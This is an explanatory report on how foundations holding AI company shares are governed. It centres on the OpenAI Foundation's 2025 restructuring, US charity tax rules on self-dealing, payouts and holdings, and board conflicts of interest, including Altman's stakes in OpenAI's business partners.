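# Governing foundations that own AI company shares: board conflicts, diversification and minimum payouts

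## Foundations that own AI company shares and the law they fall under

A foundation is usually understood as a charity that holds assets and gives money away. Some foundations keep most of their wealth in a single company, and a few control that company. Danish industrial foundations have controlled companies for generations, and Italy's banking foundations grew out of the country's savings banks. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, is a newer example. It held interests in that company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

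The directors of a foundation that owns shares in an AI company owe their loyalty to a public purpose, but the company supplies nearly all of the foundation's wealth and often some of its directors. Lawmakers and regulators have tried to keep such foundations loyal to their purpose with three kinds of rule. They restrict conflicts of interest on the board, sometimes with waiting periods for former executives. They limit how much a foundation may hold in one company. They also require it to spend a minimum share of its assets each year. In the United States, which of these rules apply to a foundation depends mostly on its tax category, and almost none apply to the OpenAI Foundation's category.

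### How a charity comes to own part of an AI company

Foundations usually come to own company shares because a founder or early investor donated stock and the foundation kept it. They can also buy shares. OpenAI's case is less common because the charity came first and later set up the company.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the board decided that gifts and grants could not pay for the work and, in 2019, set up a for-profit arm that could take private investment. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company that served as general partner of the new investment partnership and also managed the operating business, in which Microsoft came to hold 49%. Investors and employees accepted a cap on their returns, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The operating agreement advised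 investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The nonprofit held this power through the partnership contracts, so it did not need to own most of the equity. Aprill and colleagues infer from the nonprofit's tax filings that its interest in the operating business was 50% or less.

A charity in this position may have up to three roles: controlling the company by choosing its directors, holding shares as an investment, and making grants. The OpenAI Foundation has all three. These roles can conflict. If the controlling charity delays a new model's release for a year because it thinks the model is unsafe, the delay may be right for the mission, but it lowers the value of the charity's shares and so reduces the money available for grants. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the announcement by OpenAI's chair, presents the link between company and charity as a strength: the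 more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth, and the more it can give. The same link means that the charity can give less when a cautious decision lowers the company's value.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but could not sustain the decision and took him back within days. Almost all of the employees, who had a stake in a business then worth a reported $80 billion to $90 billion, had threatened to leave. Most of the directors who voted to remove Altman had no financial interest in the for-profit entities. Aprill and colleagues argue that, if public reports of the dispute were right, those directors were doing their legal duty, which was to advance the charity's purposes.

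Gad Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the outsiders meant to speak for the public in structures of this kind often lack the tools or influence to restrain profit-seeking insiders. Investors can also get round profit caps, Weiss argues, especially if they have strategic reasons for investing. Weiss warns, however, that a badly designed structure can drive away the capital and talent that safe development needs. One boardroom crisis is thin evidence for such a general argument, but it is good evidence that the right to appoint and dismiss is weaker when staff and investors can leave.

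### The October 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to drop the profit caps and the nonprofit's complete control. A coalition called Eyes on OpenAI and other opponents organised against the plans, and the company spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 removed the profit caps but left the nonprofit in control.

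OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation and that the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside profit. It lists the Foundation's stake as 26% of the ordinary equity, worth about $130 billion when the Foundation received it. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls OpenAI even though it is not the largest shareholder. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion, which matches a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

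The Foundation can appoint every member of the company's board, and replace any of them at any time, through Class N stock, which only it holds and which is separate from its ordinary equity. This separation matters for the rules on diversification. In most companies, a controlling owner who sells shares also gives up votes, but the Foundation could in principle sell ordinary shares to pay for grants and still choose the board.

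The 2025 memorandum, OpenAI's agreement of 27 October 2025 with the California Attorney General, put conditions on how the Foundation uses that power. Directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when making safety decisions. A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety practices across the group. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, interprets the committee's powers as including an effective right to halt the release of a model. The campaign calls the restructuring as a whole a major loss for the public, but concedes that the nonprofit kept this one critical responsibility.

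Others doubt that the public benefit corporation suits a company like OpenAI. Delaware wrote the statute for ordinary businesses that wanted to add a public purpose. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt points out that OpenAI did the reverse, changing from a mission-driven entity to one that can legitimately pursue profit. Goldblatt argues that several of the statute's protections therefore do not work as intended, and that the design creates real friction but at the wrong times.

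### Was 26% a fair price?

In 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up a valuable claim on everything above the cap on investors' returns. That claim would have been worth very little if OpenAI did moderately well and an enormous amount if it had unprecedented success. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported at the time.

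OpenAI replies that the 26% stake is only part of the Foundation's payment. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if the share price after 15 years is more than ten times its 2025 level. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold price would value the company at about $5 trillion. Issuing new shares would raise that figure.

The usual formula for such a right is short. Let *N* be the number of shares the warrant covers, *K* the set price and *P* the share price at the end of the 15 years. The warrant is then worth

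*N* × (*P* − *K*) if *P* is above *K*, and nothing otherwise.

If the company settles this in shares, the holder receives *N* × (1 − *K*/*P*) of them. That is half of *N* when the price is twice *K*, and nine-tenths of *N* when it is ten times *K*. This fits OpenAI's description, in which the Foundation receives more equity the further the price rises above the set level. So the warrant restores part of the old claim on extreme success. The size of that part depends on *N*, for which OpenAI's description gives no figure, only the phrase "significant additional equity". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the warrant meets Mowshowitz's objection.

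### What the Foundation has and what it gives

The charity's assets changed drastically in a single year. In its annual Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, for 2024, it reported one employee and total assets of $14.7 million, nearly all of it cash. It listed no investments, although it controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

| Date | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
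|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Total assets of the nonprofit | $14.7 million | OpenAI's Form 990 |
| 28 October 2025 | 26% equity stake | about $130 billion | OpenAI |
| 31 December 2025 | Equity stake | about $140.2 billion | EconoTimes |
| 31 December 2025 | Rights to further shares | $26.8 billion | EconoTimes |

The share rights in the last row are presumably the warrant. They make up 16% of the $167 billion total, a large share for a right that pays nothing unless the share price multiplies by ten. An option with many years to run can have a high value long before it is worth exercising, and the valuation depends heavily on assumptions about how far the share price may swing. The equity figure of $140.2 billion is only somewhat firmer, because it is an estimate for shares that had no public market. If the Foundation still held 26% at the end of the year, that figure implies a company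 worth about $539 billion.

The Chinese outlet TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* ranks the Foundation above both Harvard University and the Gates Foundation by assets.

Giving has grown more slowly. The nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million, to more than 200 organisations, in 2025. The 2025 total is about 0.025% of $167 billion, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation received its shares only in the last days of October. Later giving is a better guide. TMTPost reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. In the October 2025 announcement, Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI, but gave no dates. The OpenAI Foundation has since added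 a third programme, for civil society and philanthropy.

Charities that hope for some of the money are most troubled by the missing dates. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* says the foundation shares nearly all of its directors with the company and has no duty to pay out any particular amount. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

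The 2024 return bears on Aguilar's question because it shows that the charity paid its directors nothing, while related organisations paid them. Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann received $140,000 each, and the others received similar or smaller sums. Fees of that size are normal for the board of a large company, but these directors were paid by the charity's affiliates while responsible for supervising the business on the charity's behalf.

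### Anthropic separates control from wealth

Anthropic separates the roles that OpenAI combines. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors, rising over time to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust has no fortune to diversify and makes no grants, so a limit on holdings or a payout floor (the minimum share of assets that a foundation must spend each year) would have no effect on it. Conflict-of-interest rules still matter, perhaps more than for a foundation, because the trust's only contribution is disinterested judgment.

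The charitable wealth connected to Anthropic is either held elsewhere or has not yet been donated. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded the grantmaker Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic early, and the couple have since moved that holding into a nonprofit vehicle. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees have pledged shares too. The rules for charities do not apply to pledged shares until they are transferred. After that, the rules that apply depend on the kind of charity that receives them. A grantmaker that holds Anthropic stock but has no say over the board has the conflicts of interest of a shareholder and a grantmaker, but not those of a controller.

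The separation means that a safety decision doesn't cost the decision-maker money, but it also leaves the trust without its own resources if it ever has to fight the company. Legal scholars have tended to treat the two designs as versions of one experiment. Fan and Nguyen trace both to worries about AI safety, and the Harvard Law Review chapter *Artificial Intelligence* argues that corporate governance tools have failed to prevent "amoral drift" at either company and will continue to fail. The chapter attributes the pressure more to the people around these companies than to ordinary shareholders. OpenAI's staff fit that description well in November 2023, while Anthropic's trust has had no comparable public test.

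### The abuses behind the 1969 Act

American tax law treats every charity that is exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code as a private foundation unless it can show that it is a public charity. The public charity category covers certain kinds of institutions, such as churches, schools and hospitals, as well as charities with broad public support and organisations that exist to support another public charity. Having the word "foundation" in its name does not affect a charity's classification.

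The line dates from the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Through the 1960s, Texas congressman Wright Patman published a series of investigations into wealthy families and their foundations, and in 1965 the Treasury Department gave Congress a *Report on Private Foundations* that listed its complaints. In a typical case, a business owner put company shares into a foundation and took an immediate tax deduction. The family ran the foundation and so kept control of the company. The shares paid small dividends or none, so the foundation had little to give away, sometimes for decades. The foundation might also lend money to the donor or buy the donor's property. An earlier law had allowed such deals on fair terms, but tax officials found fairness very hard to police. By 1969 Congress was also angry about foundations' political activity, especially Ford Foundation grants for voter registration in Cleveland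 and to former aides of Robert Kennedy.

In response, the Act imposed taxes that work as penalties. The table compares the main current rules with the treatment of public charities.

| Rule | What it means for a private foundation | Position of a public charity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing | Bans most transactions with insiders, fair or not | May deal with insiders on fair terms |
| Payout floor | Must spend roughly 5% of investment assets a year | No general floor |
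| Business holdings | May own, together with insiders, 20% of a company's voting stock in most cases | No limit, with exceptions for some types |
| Risky investments | Pays a tax on investments that endanger its purpose | State law on prudent investing only |
| Restricted spending | Pays a tax on lobbying, electioneering and some unsupervised grants | May lobby within limits |
| Investment income | Pays 1.39% of net income, including gains on shares | Generally pays nothing |

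Congress did not adopt the Treasury's 1965 proposal that, once a foundation was 25 years old, the donor and people close to the donor should fill no more than a quarter of its board seats. The 1969 Act therefore restricts what insiders may do with a foundation's money but places almost no limits on who may sit on its board, so the rules on board conflicts have had to come from elsewhere.

### Why the OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity

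When OpenAI's nonprofit renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, some commentators thought it had become a private foundation. The main analysis of the question is *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* by Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law at UCLA. She concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity. She also examines what would follow if it were a private foundation, and raises concerns about some of the rules that now apply to both kinds of organization.

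The calculation on the Foundation's tax return helps show how a charity with one very large asset can count as publicly supported. The test divides the charity's gifts from the public over five years by its total support over the same period, which is all gifts plus investment income such as interest and dividends. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support, except that gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full. A charity passes if the result is at least one third.

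For 2020 to 2024 OpenAI reported public support of $7,693,730 and total support of $8,868,826. The result is 86.75%, far above the line.

The calculation measures income, not wealth, so a $130 billion stake that pays no dividend adds nothing to the denominator. It also excludes gains from selling shares. The OpenAI Foundation could therefore be the richest charity in the country and still count, for this test, as an organisation supported by $7.7 million of gifts.

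The 86.75% result is also fragile. In the return for 2025, the 2020 gifts drop out of the five-year window. The four remaining years contain about $5.0 million of public support and $6.1 million of total support. With no new gifts, the Foundation could add only about $9 million of interest and dividends before public support fell below one third of the total. A dividend of less than 0.01% on its OpenAI shares would be enough to push it below that threshold. Without new gifts, almost no public support would remain in the window that ends in 2028, when the $5.0 million of gifts from 2023 also drops out.

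Holding a single stock that pays no dividends therefore helps the Foundation stay a public charity, and diversifying endangers that status unless gifts from the public also rise. Suppose the Foundation sold $1 billion of OpenAI stock and bought government bonds paying 4%. The sale would not count in the public support calculation, but the $40 million of interest each year would. On the figures above, one year of that interest would lower public support to about 11%.

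A cash gift from OpenAI Group would not solve the problem, because all of it would count towards total support, while the amount counted as public support could be at most 2% of that total. The Foundation has other options. A charity whose public support falls below one third of the total can still qualify at 10% if other facts show that it depends on the public, and the tax authorities can disregard unusually large and unexpected gifts. The Foundation might also reorganise as a supporting organisation of another public charity, though some types of supporting organisation face their own payout requirement and limits on business holdings.

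### What reclassification would change

Private foundation rules would affect the Foundation substantially. A 5% minimum payout on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year, about 200 times what the Foundation gave in 2025, although lawyers would dispute which assets count. The 26% stake exceeds the 20% ownership limit even without counting insiders' shares. Selling $10 billion of stock with a negligible original cost would incur about $139 million in tax, a small effect compared with the others.

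The ban on self-dealing would restrict ordinary transactions between the charity and the company. Under the 1969 rules, a company becomes an insider if it has given a foundation more than $5,000 and its gifts exceed 2% of everything the foundation has ever received. If OpenAI Group met both conditions, the Foundation could no longer buy computing services from it, even at a discount, and could sell shares back to it only under a narrow exception.

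The argument that the Foundation should be treated as a private foundation, and so face these rules, is that it looks very much like what worried Congress in the 1960s: a fortune in one company's stock, largely the same people on both boards, and a long wait before most of the money goes to charity. Public charities are exempt from the 1969 rules partly on the theory that a charity that must keep appealing to many donors has many people watching it. Gifts of $7.7 million over five years are too small to provide that oversight for a charity with $167 billion.

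The case against the rules is that they would break the arrangement the attorneys general had just negotiated. Congress wanted to stop foundations from running companies, but the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to pursue its charitable purpose by controlling the company. An ownership limit that forced it to give up that control would remove the one owner with a duty to put the mission first. This argument is strong against the ownership limit but much weaker against a payout floor or a ban on self-dealing, because the Foundation could obey either of those and keep all its Class N stock.

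## Conflicts of interest: disclosure, recusal and prohibition

A director has a conflict of interest when he or she must make a decision on behalf of one party but has something else at stake that could sway it. Having a conflict does not imply wrongdoing. A director with a large conflict may still decide well, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether the conflict swayed the decision, and sometimes the director can't either. A ban on self-dealing would remove only some of the conflicts on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

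The most familiar conflict arises when a director owns shares in the company. They gain when the share price rises, so they have a personal reason to prefer an early product launch to a cautious one. Sam Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

A director's business dealings with the company can create other conflicts. The director may own part of a supplier, run a business that is a customer, or manage a fund that invests alongside the company. A supplier's owner gains if OpenAI overpays, which hurts the charity and OpenAI's other shareholders. The head of a business that buys from OpenAI gains from low prices and early access to new models.

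Directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company owe duties to each, and that conflict exists even if they earn nothing from either. Some directors hope to get a job at the company, to have it invest in their next venture, or just to stay on good terms with important people in the industry. Such hopes are very hard to regulate because they are rarely documented.

### What each remedy can reach

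| Remedy | What it does | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tells the board, a regulator or the public about the interest | The interest itself, which stays in place, and hopes that nobody admits to |
| Recusal | Takes the director out of the discussion and the vote | Conflicts that touch nearly every decision, such as duties to two boards |
| Review by disinterested directors | Gives the decision to people with nothing at stake | Gratitude or deference towards the colleague whose deal it is |
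| Divestment | Makes the director sell the shares | Outside jobs, duties to two bodies and hopes of favour |
| Outright ban | Stops the deal, even at a good price | Any conflict that does not involve a forbidden deal |

The value of a recusal depends on when it starts. A director who skips only the board's vote on a deal can still influence the proposal, the negotiation and the later management of the contract. Recusal also leaves fewer directors to make the decision. If six members of a nine-person board must recuse themselves, the remaining three decide, and they may know the least about the business.

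The other remedies all depend on disclosure, because nobody can review or forbid a deal without knowing that a director has an interest in it.

### The ban for private foundations and the fair-value test for public charities

Section 4941 of the tax code bans self-dealing by private foundations. Section 4958 sets the fair-value test for public charities, which applies to the OpenAI Foundation.

Each section first identifies the insiders, whom the law calls "disqualified persons". For a private foundation, the U.S. Code's *Definitions and special rules* covers large donors, the foundation's managers and people who own more than 20% of a company that is a large donor. It also covers their close relatives and any company in which insiders together hold more than 35% of the votes. Section 4958 covers people in a position to exercise substantial influence over the charity. It treats their relatives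 in much the same way and applies the same 35% threshold to companies.

A private foundation should next compare the deal with the list in the U.S. Code's *Taxes on self-dealing*, which includes sales, leases, loans, the supply of goods and services, and pay, whether "direct or indirect". If an insider is on the other side of a listed deal, the price is irrelevant. PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §4941* summarises the main exception as reasonable pay for services that the foundation needs.

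For a public charity, officials next compare the value of what the charity gave the insider with the value of what the insider gave in return. Any difference in the insider's favour is an "excess benefit", and only that excess is taxed.

The IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing* and *Intermediate sanctions* give the tax rates for insiders, and *Section 4958* gives the rate for a public charity's managers.

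| | Private foundation (section 4941) | Public charity (section 4958) |
|---|---|---|
| First tax on the insider | 10% of the whole amount, for each year or part of a year | 25% of the excess, once |
| Tax on managers who knowingly take part | 5% of the whole amount, for each year or part of a year | 10% of the excess, once |
| Further tax on an insider who does not put the deal right | 200% of the whole amount | 200% of the excess |

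Suppose a director sells a charity a building worth $10 million for $12 million. If the charity is a private foundation, the director owes $1.2 million in tax for each year or part of a year until the sale is reversed, plus at least $24 million if it isn't reversed in time. If the charity is a public charity, the director owes 25% of the $2 million excess, or $500,000, plus another $4 million if the director doesn't repay the excess.

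Now suppose the director sells the same building for $9 million, which is less than its market value. No one owes tax if the buyer is a public charity, but a sale to a private foundation still breaks the rule. The director then owes $1 million a year, because the tax applies to the market value when that is higher than the price.

Managers risk much less, because both sections cap their initial tax at $20,000 for each deal. That is too little to deter them on a computing contract worth $10 billion.

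Public charities also have a safe harbour. If directors without a conflict approve the deal in advance, use data on comparable deals and record their reasons at the time, the tax authorities must presume that the price was fair unless they can show otherwise. This gives charities a good reason to use disinterested review, but the protection is weak if the comparisons are poor.

A ban blocks some good deals, but it is much easier to enforce than a fair-value test. A valuer can price a building from the sale prices of nearby buildings, but would find it far more difficult to price an option on electricity from a fusion plant that does not yet exist, or a custom order of chips from a start-up. AI companies make many deals that are hard to price in this way, so the fair-value test is least reliable for the deals the OpenAI Foundation most needs to check.

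### California's cap on interested directors

California also limits "interested persons" to at most 49% of the board seats at a nonprofit public benefit corporation, under section 5227 of its Corporations Code. Interested persons are people the corporation has paid for services in the past 12 months, apart from reasonable fees for serving as a director, and their close relatives.

The cap almost certainly does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, because it applies to nonprofits organised under California law and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is consistent with this reading. It treats the nonprofit as a "foreign" corporation that holds charitable assets in California, which gives the Attorney General power to supervise those assets, but it defines the directors' duties by Delaware law, which has no comparable cap.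 The Attorney General could have asked OpenAI to accept California's cap as a condition of the restructuring, but the memorandum contains no such term.

Even if the cap applied, it might not cover any of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors. It counts only payments from the charity itself, and affiliates have paid these directors. Shares in a supplier and jobs at a customer do not count either. The cap suits a small charity that puts its own staff on its board, but it would do little about directors' interests in a company the charity controls or in businesses connected to that company.

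### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

The best public evidence about a Foundation director's outside interests comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued over OpenAI's change from charity to business. He asked for $150 billion in damages and for Altman's removal as an officer and director. The case was tried in Oakland in spring 2026.

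On 12 May Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters reported stakes of $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company, $633 million in the payments firm Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

The Helion deal shows why it matters when recusal begins, because Altman recommended the deal before stepping aside from the final decisions. He first invested in Helion in 2015, chaired its board for about a decade and put in $375 million in 2021. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for the deal. When the two companies signed an agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign. When Molo asked what the recusal had involved,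 Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", as GeekWire reported from the court's audio stream. He also acknowledged that securing energy and computing power took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, including while he chaired Helion.

Altman's defence has some force. He pointed out that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that the 2024 agreement only gave it the chance to buy some later. But a famous future customer can considerably raise the value of a company that has nothing to sell yet. Private investors valued Helion, which has no revenue, at $5.4 billion. A 10% rise in that value would have been worth about $170 million to Altman, even if OpenAI never bought any power.

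In a letter to Altman on 8 May, the House Oversight Committee similarly said it wanted to prevent the use of charitable funds for "artificially increasing the market value of other companies" in which executives or directors held interests.

The fair-value test is poorly suited to this problem because it compares what OpenAI gave Helion with what OpenAI got back. A higher valuation from Helion's investors is not a payment from OpenAI, so the excess benefit could be zero even if Altman's gain is large.

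Making the Foundation a private foundation would not clearly help. Altman owns roughly one-third of Helion, just below the 35% of votes that would make Helion an insider under either section. The American Bazaar reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also disclosed a stake in Helion. If the tax authorities counted Brockman as an insider, the two holdings together might pass that threshold, depending on the size of his stake and the shares' voting rights. These details are a poor basis for deciding whether the rules cover such an important deal.

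Altman did less to keep his distance from a data deal with Reddit in May 2024. His Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million when the company went public two months earlier. Molo told him he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, and that other people were in the room. The board was to approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". If recusal means leaving the discussion as well as the vote, he did not recuse himself. The arrangement was closer to having disinterested directors review a deal that the conflicted person had negotiated.

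Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025. Selling after the deal ends the conflict for future decisions, but the seller keeps whatever the deal added to the share price. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, as Helion and OpenAI explored a larger agreement, so he no longer owed duties to both companies. He kept his one-third stake in Helion.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the restructuring, ranks a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras first among these deals. It values the contract at $20 billion, compared with about $10 billion in press reports at the time of the trial. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. But Helion is the far more serious case if the worry is personal gain, because Altman's Cerebras stake was worth only $3.2 million, less than one five-hundredth of his stake in Helion.

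Ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission on the day of Altman's testimony. They asked it to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sells shares to the public. The commission declined to comment.

The trial did not settle whether Altman's recusals were adequate. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk said he would appeal.

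### An independence test that the company's board applies to itself

Altman is the only OpenAI executive on either board, but several other directors do business with the company. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors in September 2026, including Altman, with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
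- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez runs Nubank and Robin Vince runs BNY, two banks that buy OpenAI's products.

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their arrival with a stock market listing that could come in 2027. A company preparing to go public has good reason to want two bank chiefs, and large firms often put customers on their boards, but it is less obvious why the charity needed them.

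Paragraph 15 of the 2025 memorandum requires independent directors to form a majority of the company's board. They may not be employees or managers and must, "in the determination of the PBC Board", have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The word "could" makes this standard strict on its face, since a director whose firm relies on OpenAI's models has an interest that could affect his judgment. But the board decides whether a director meets it, and paragraph 15 does not stop directors from voting on their own independence.

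The number of independent directors depends heavily on how the board interprets the test. In September 2026 the company's board had nine members, so a majority was five. If the board excludes only managers, eight directors are independent. If it also excludes everyone with the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain lists, only three are: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. To reach five, the board would have to treat only two of the five outside directors with ties as independent. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI's position on paragraph 15 as "potentially noncompliant", but accepts that the company passes on a narrow reading. That rating seems fair, because outsiders can't check the board's reasoning. The campaign has asked OpenAI to publish the standard it uses and the names of the directors who meet it.

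Stock exchanges use a firmer test, which anyone with the accounts can check. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, a director is not independent if he or she works for a firm whose payments to or from the company in a recent year exceed $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater. But a big customer can spend a lot without crossing the threshold, which is $400 million a year for a bank with revenue of $20 billion. A young company that builds its product on OpenAI's models could cross its much lower threshold far more easily, so Vince might count as independent under this test while Taylor would not.

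Even that test may not apply after a listing. The exchange does not require a majority of independent directors if one holder has more than half of the votes for directors, and the Foundation's Class N stock would probably qualify OpenAI for this exemption. Paragraph 15 might then be the only rule that requires most of the company's directors to be independent.

Paragraph 16 adds "robust" conflict policies and three committees at the company, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. Only independent directors may sit on them. The paragraph uses the same definition of independence as paragraph 15, so a lenient reading of that definition would apply to all three committees. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees exist and no published details of the conflict policy, and rates compliance as uncertain. The Foundation has some control because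 the company needs its written approval to amend the governance guidelines, but that control would be stronger if most of the Foundation's directors did not also sit on the company's board.

LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition that opposed the restructuring, telling reporters in October 2025 that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Her underlying complaint has held up well, because the memorandum set a demanding standard but let the company's board judge its own members.

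### Grants that help the company

The Foundation can have a conflict even when none of its directors stands to gain. A grant may serve the public but also save the company money, improve its reputation or influence research on its products. Recusal does little to help, because the interest comes from the charity's tie to the company, and most of the directors share it.

The clearest dispute concerns RAISE US, a national organisation that helps states and employers prepare workers for AI. It launched in June 2026 with more than $500 million in commitments and a target of $1 billion. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) describes competing AI companies paying to address the harm their technology could do to jobs. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) lists the main backers, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI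 Foundation, as leading technology companies, although the OpenAI Foundation is a charity. Altman gave the OpenAI Foundation's statement under his title as OpenAI's chief executive.

Not For Private Gain objects that the other technology companies appeared to be spending their own money, while OpenAI's contribution came from charitable funds. If the Foundation spends $10 million on something the company would otherwise have bought, it gives the company a $10 million subsidy. At the Foundation's original stake of 26%, about $7.4 million of that benefit goes to Microsoft, employees and other investors.

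There is still a decent case for the grant. Helping workers through the spread of AI fits the Foundation's mission, as Not For Private Gain itself accepts, and state governments and workers stand to gain far more from the grant than OpenAI does in reputation. The dispute depends on what the company would have done without the Foundation, which outsiders can't observe. But Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft all paid, so OpenAI's company would quite likely have paid too.

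As a precaution of its own, RAISE US accepts no corporate contributions for its Policy Lab, which will develop and test proposals for governments. It is unclear whether the OpenAI Foundation's money counts as corporate. If it doesn't, the foundation could fund policy work that Microsoft and Anthropic cannot.

Neither tax regime helps much with such grants. If a private foundation paid the company's binding pledge, the payment would be self-dealing because it would settle an insider's debt. Without a pledge, the goodwill from a grant is too incidental to count as self-dealing. Under the fair-value test, goodwill is very hard to price. The IRS's *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions* notes that the agency can still propose to revoke a charity's exemption in appropriate cases, but that would punish the charity for a benefit that went to the company.

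The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake, and Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has not made clear where its own shares would come from. If the company issued new shares, every holder's stake would shrink in proportion, and the Foundation's 26% would fall to 24.7%. If the Foundation handed over its own shares, its stake would fall to 21% and the other investors' stakes would not change. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the difference is about $31 billion.

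Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, also accuse OpenAI of "grantwashing", by which they mean giving small research grants that make a company look responsible while it withholds the data that would make the research useful. They criticise a programme of up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health. It offered $5,000 to $100,000 per project, while the median grant from America's National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. It did not offer researchers OpenAI's records of how people use ChatGPT. Matias and Epps also report from their own research that grieving families who blame technology firms refuse to talk to scientists who take those firms' money.

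The charge is reasonable, but it does not apply to the Foundation. The programme belonged to the company's safety systems organisation, as OpenAI (2025) stated on the application page, and company staff helped to choose the winners. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) describes the grants as strengthening "our own safety efforts" as well as the wider field. A company that funds research with its own money, for its own stated purposes, is not misusing charitable funds, though it may still distort the research. The Foundation would face the same problem if it funded studies of harm from OpenAI's products, since a damaging result could lower the value of its main asset.

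The limited evidence so far suggests that the Foundation's own grants do not silence critics. PICO California, a network of faith and community organisers that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 from the Foundation's $50 million People-First AI Fund. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more. However, during the Musk case OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the same coalition, for their internal communications. PICO is also only one grantee, and its grant was for general support. Unlike a scientist who studies what chatbots do to suicidal teenagers, it can do its work without OpenAI's data.

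## Boards shared by the foundation and the company

Recusal works when a conflict affects one or two directors and the others can decide without them. At the OpenAI Foundation, nine of the eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine owe duties to both organizations when the interests of the foundation and the company differ, and if they all recused themselves, two directors would be left to decide.

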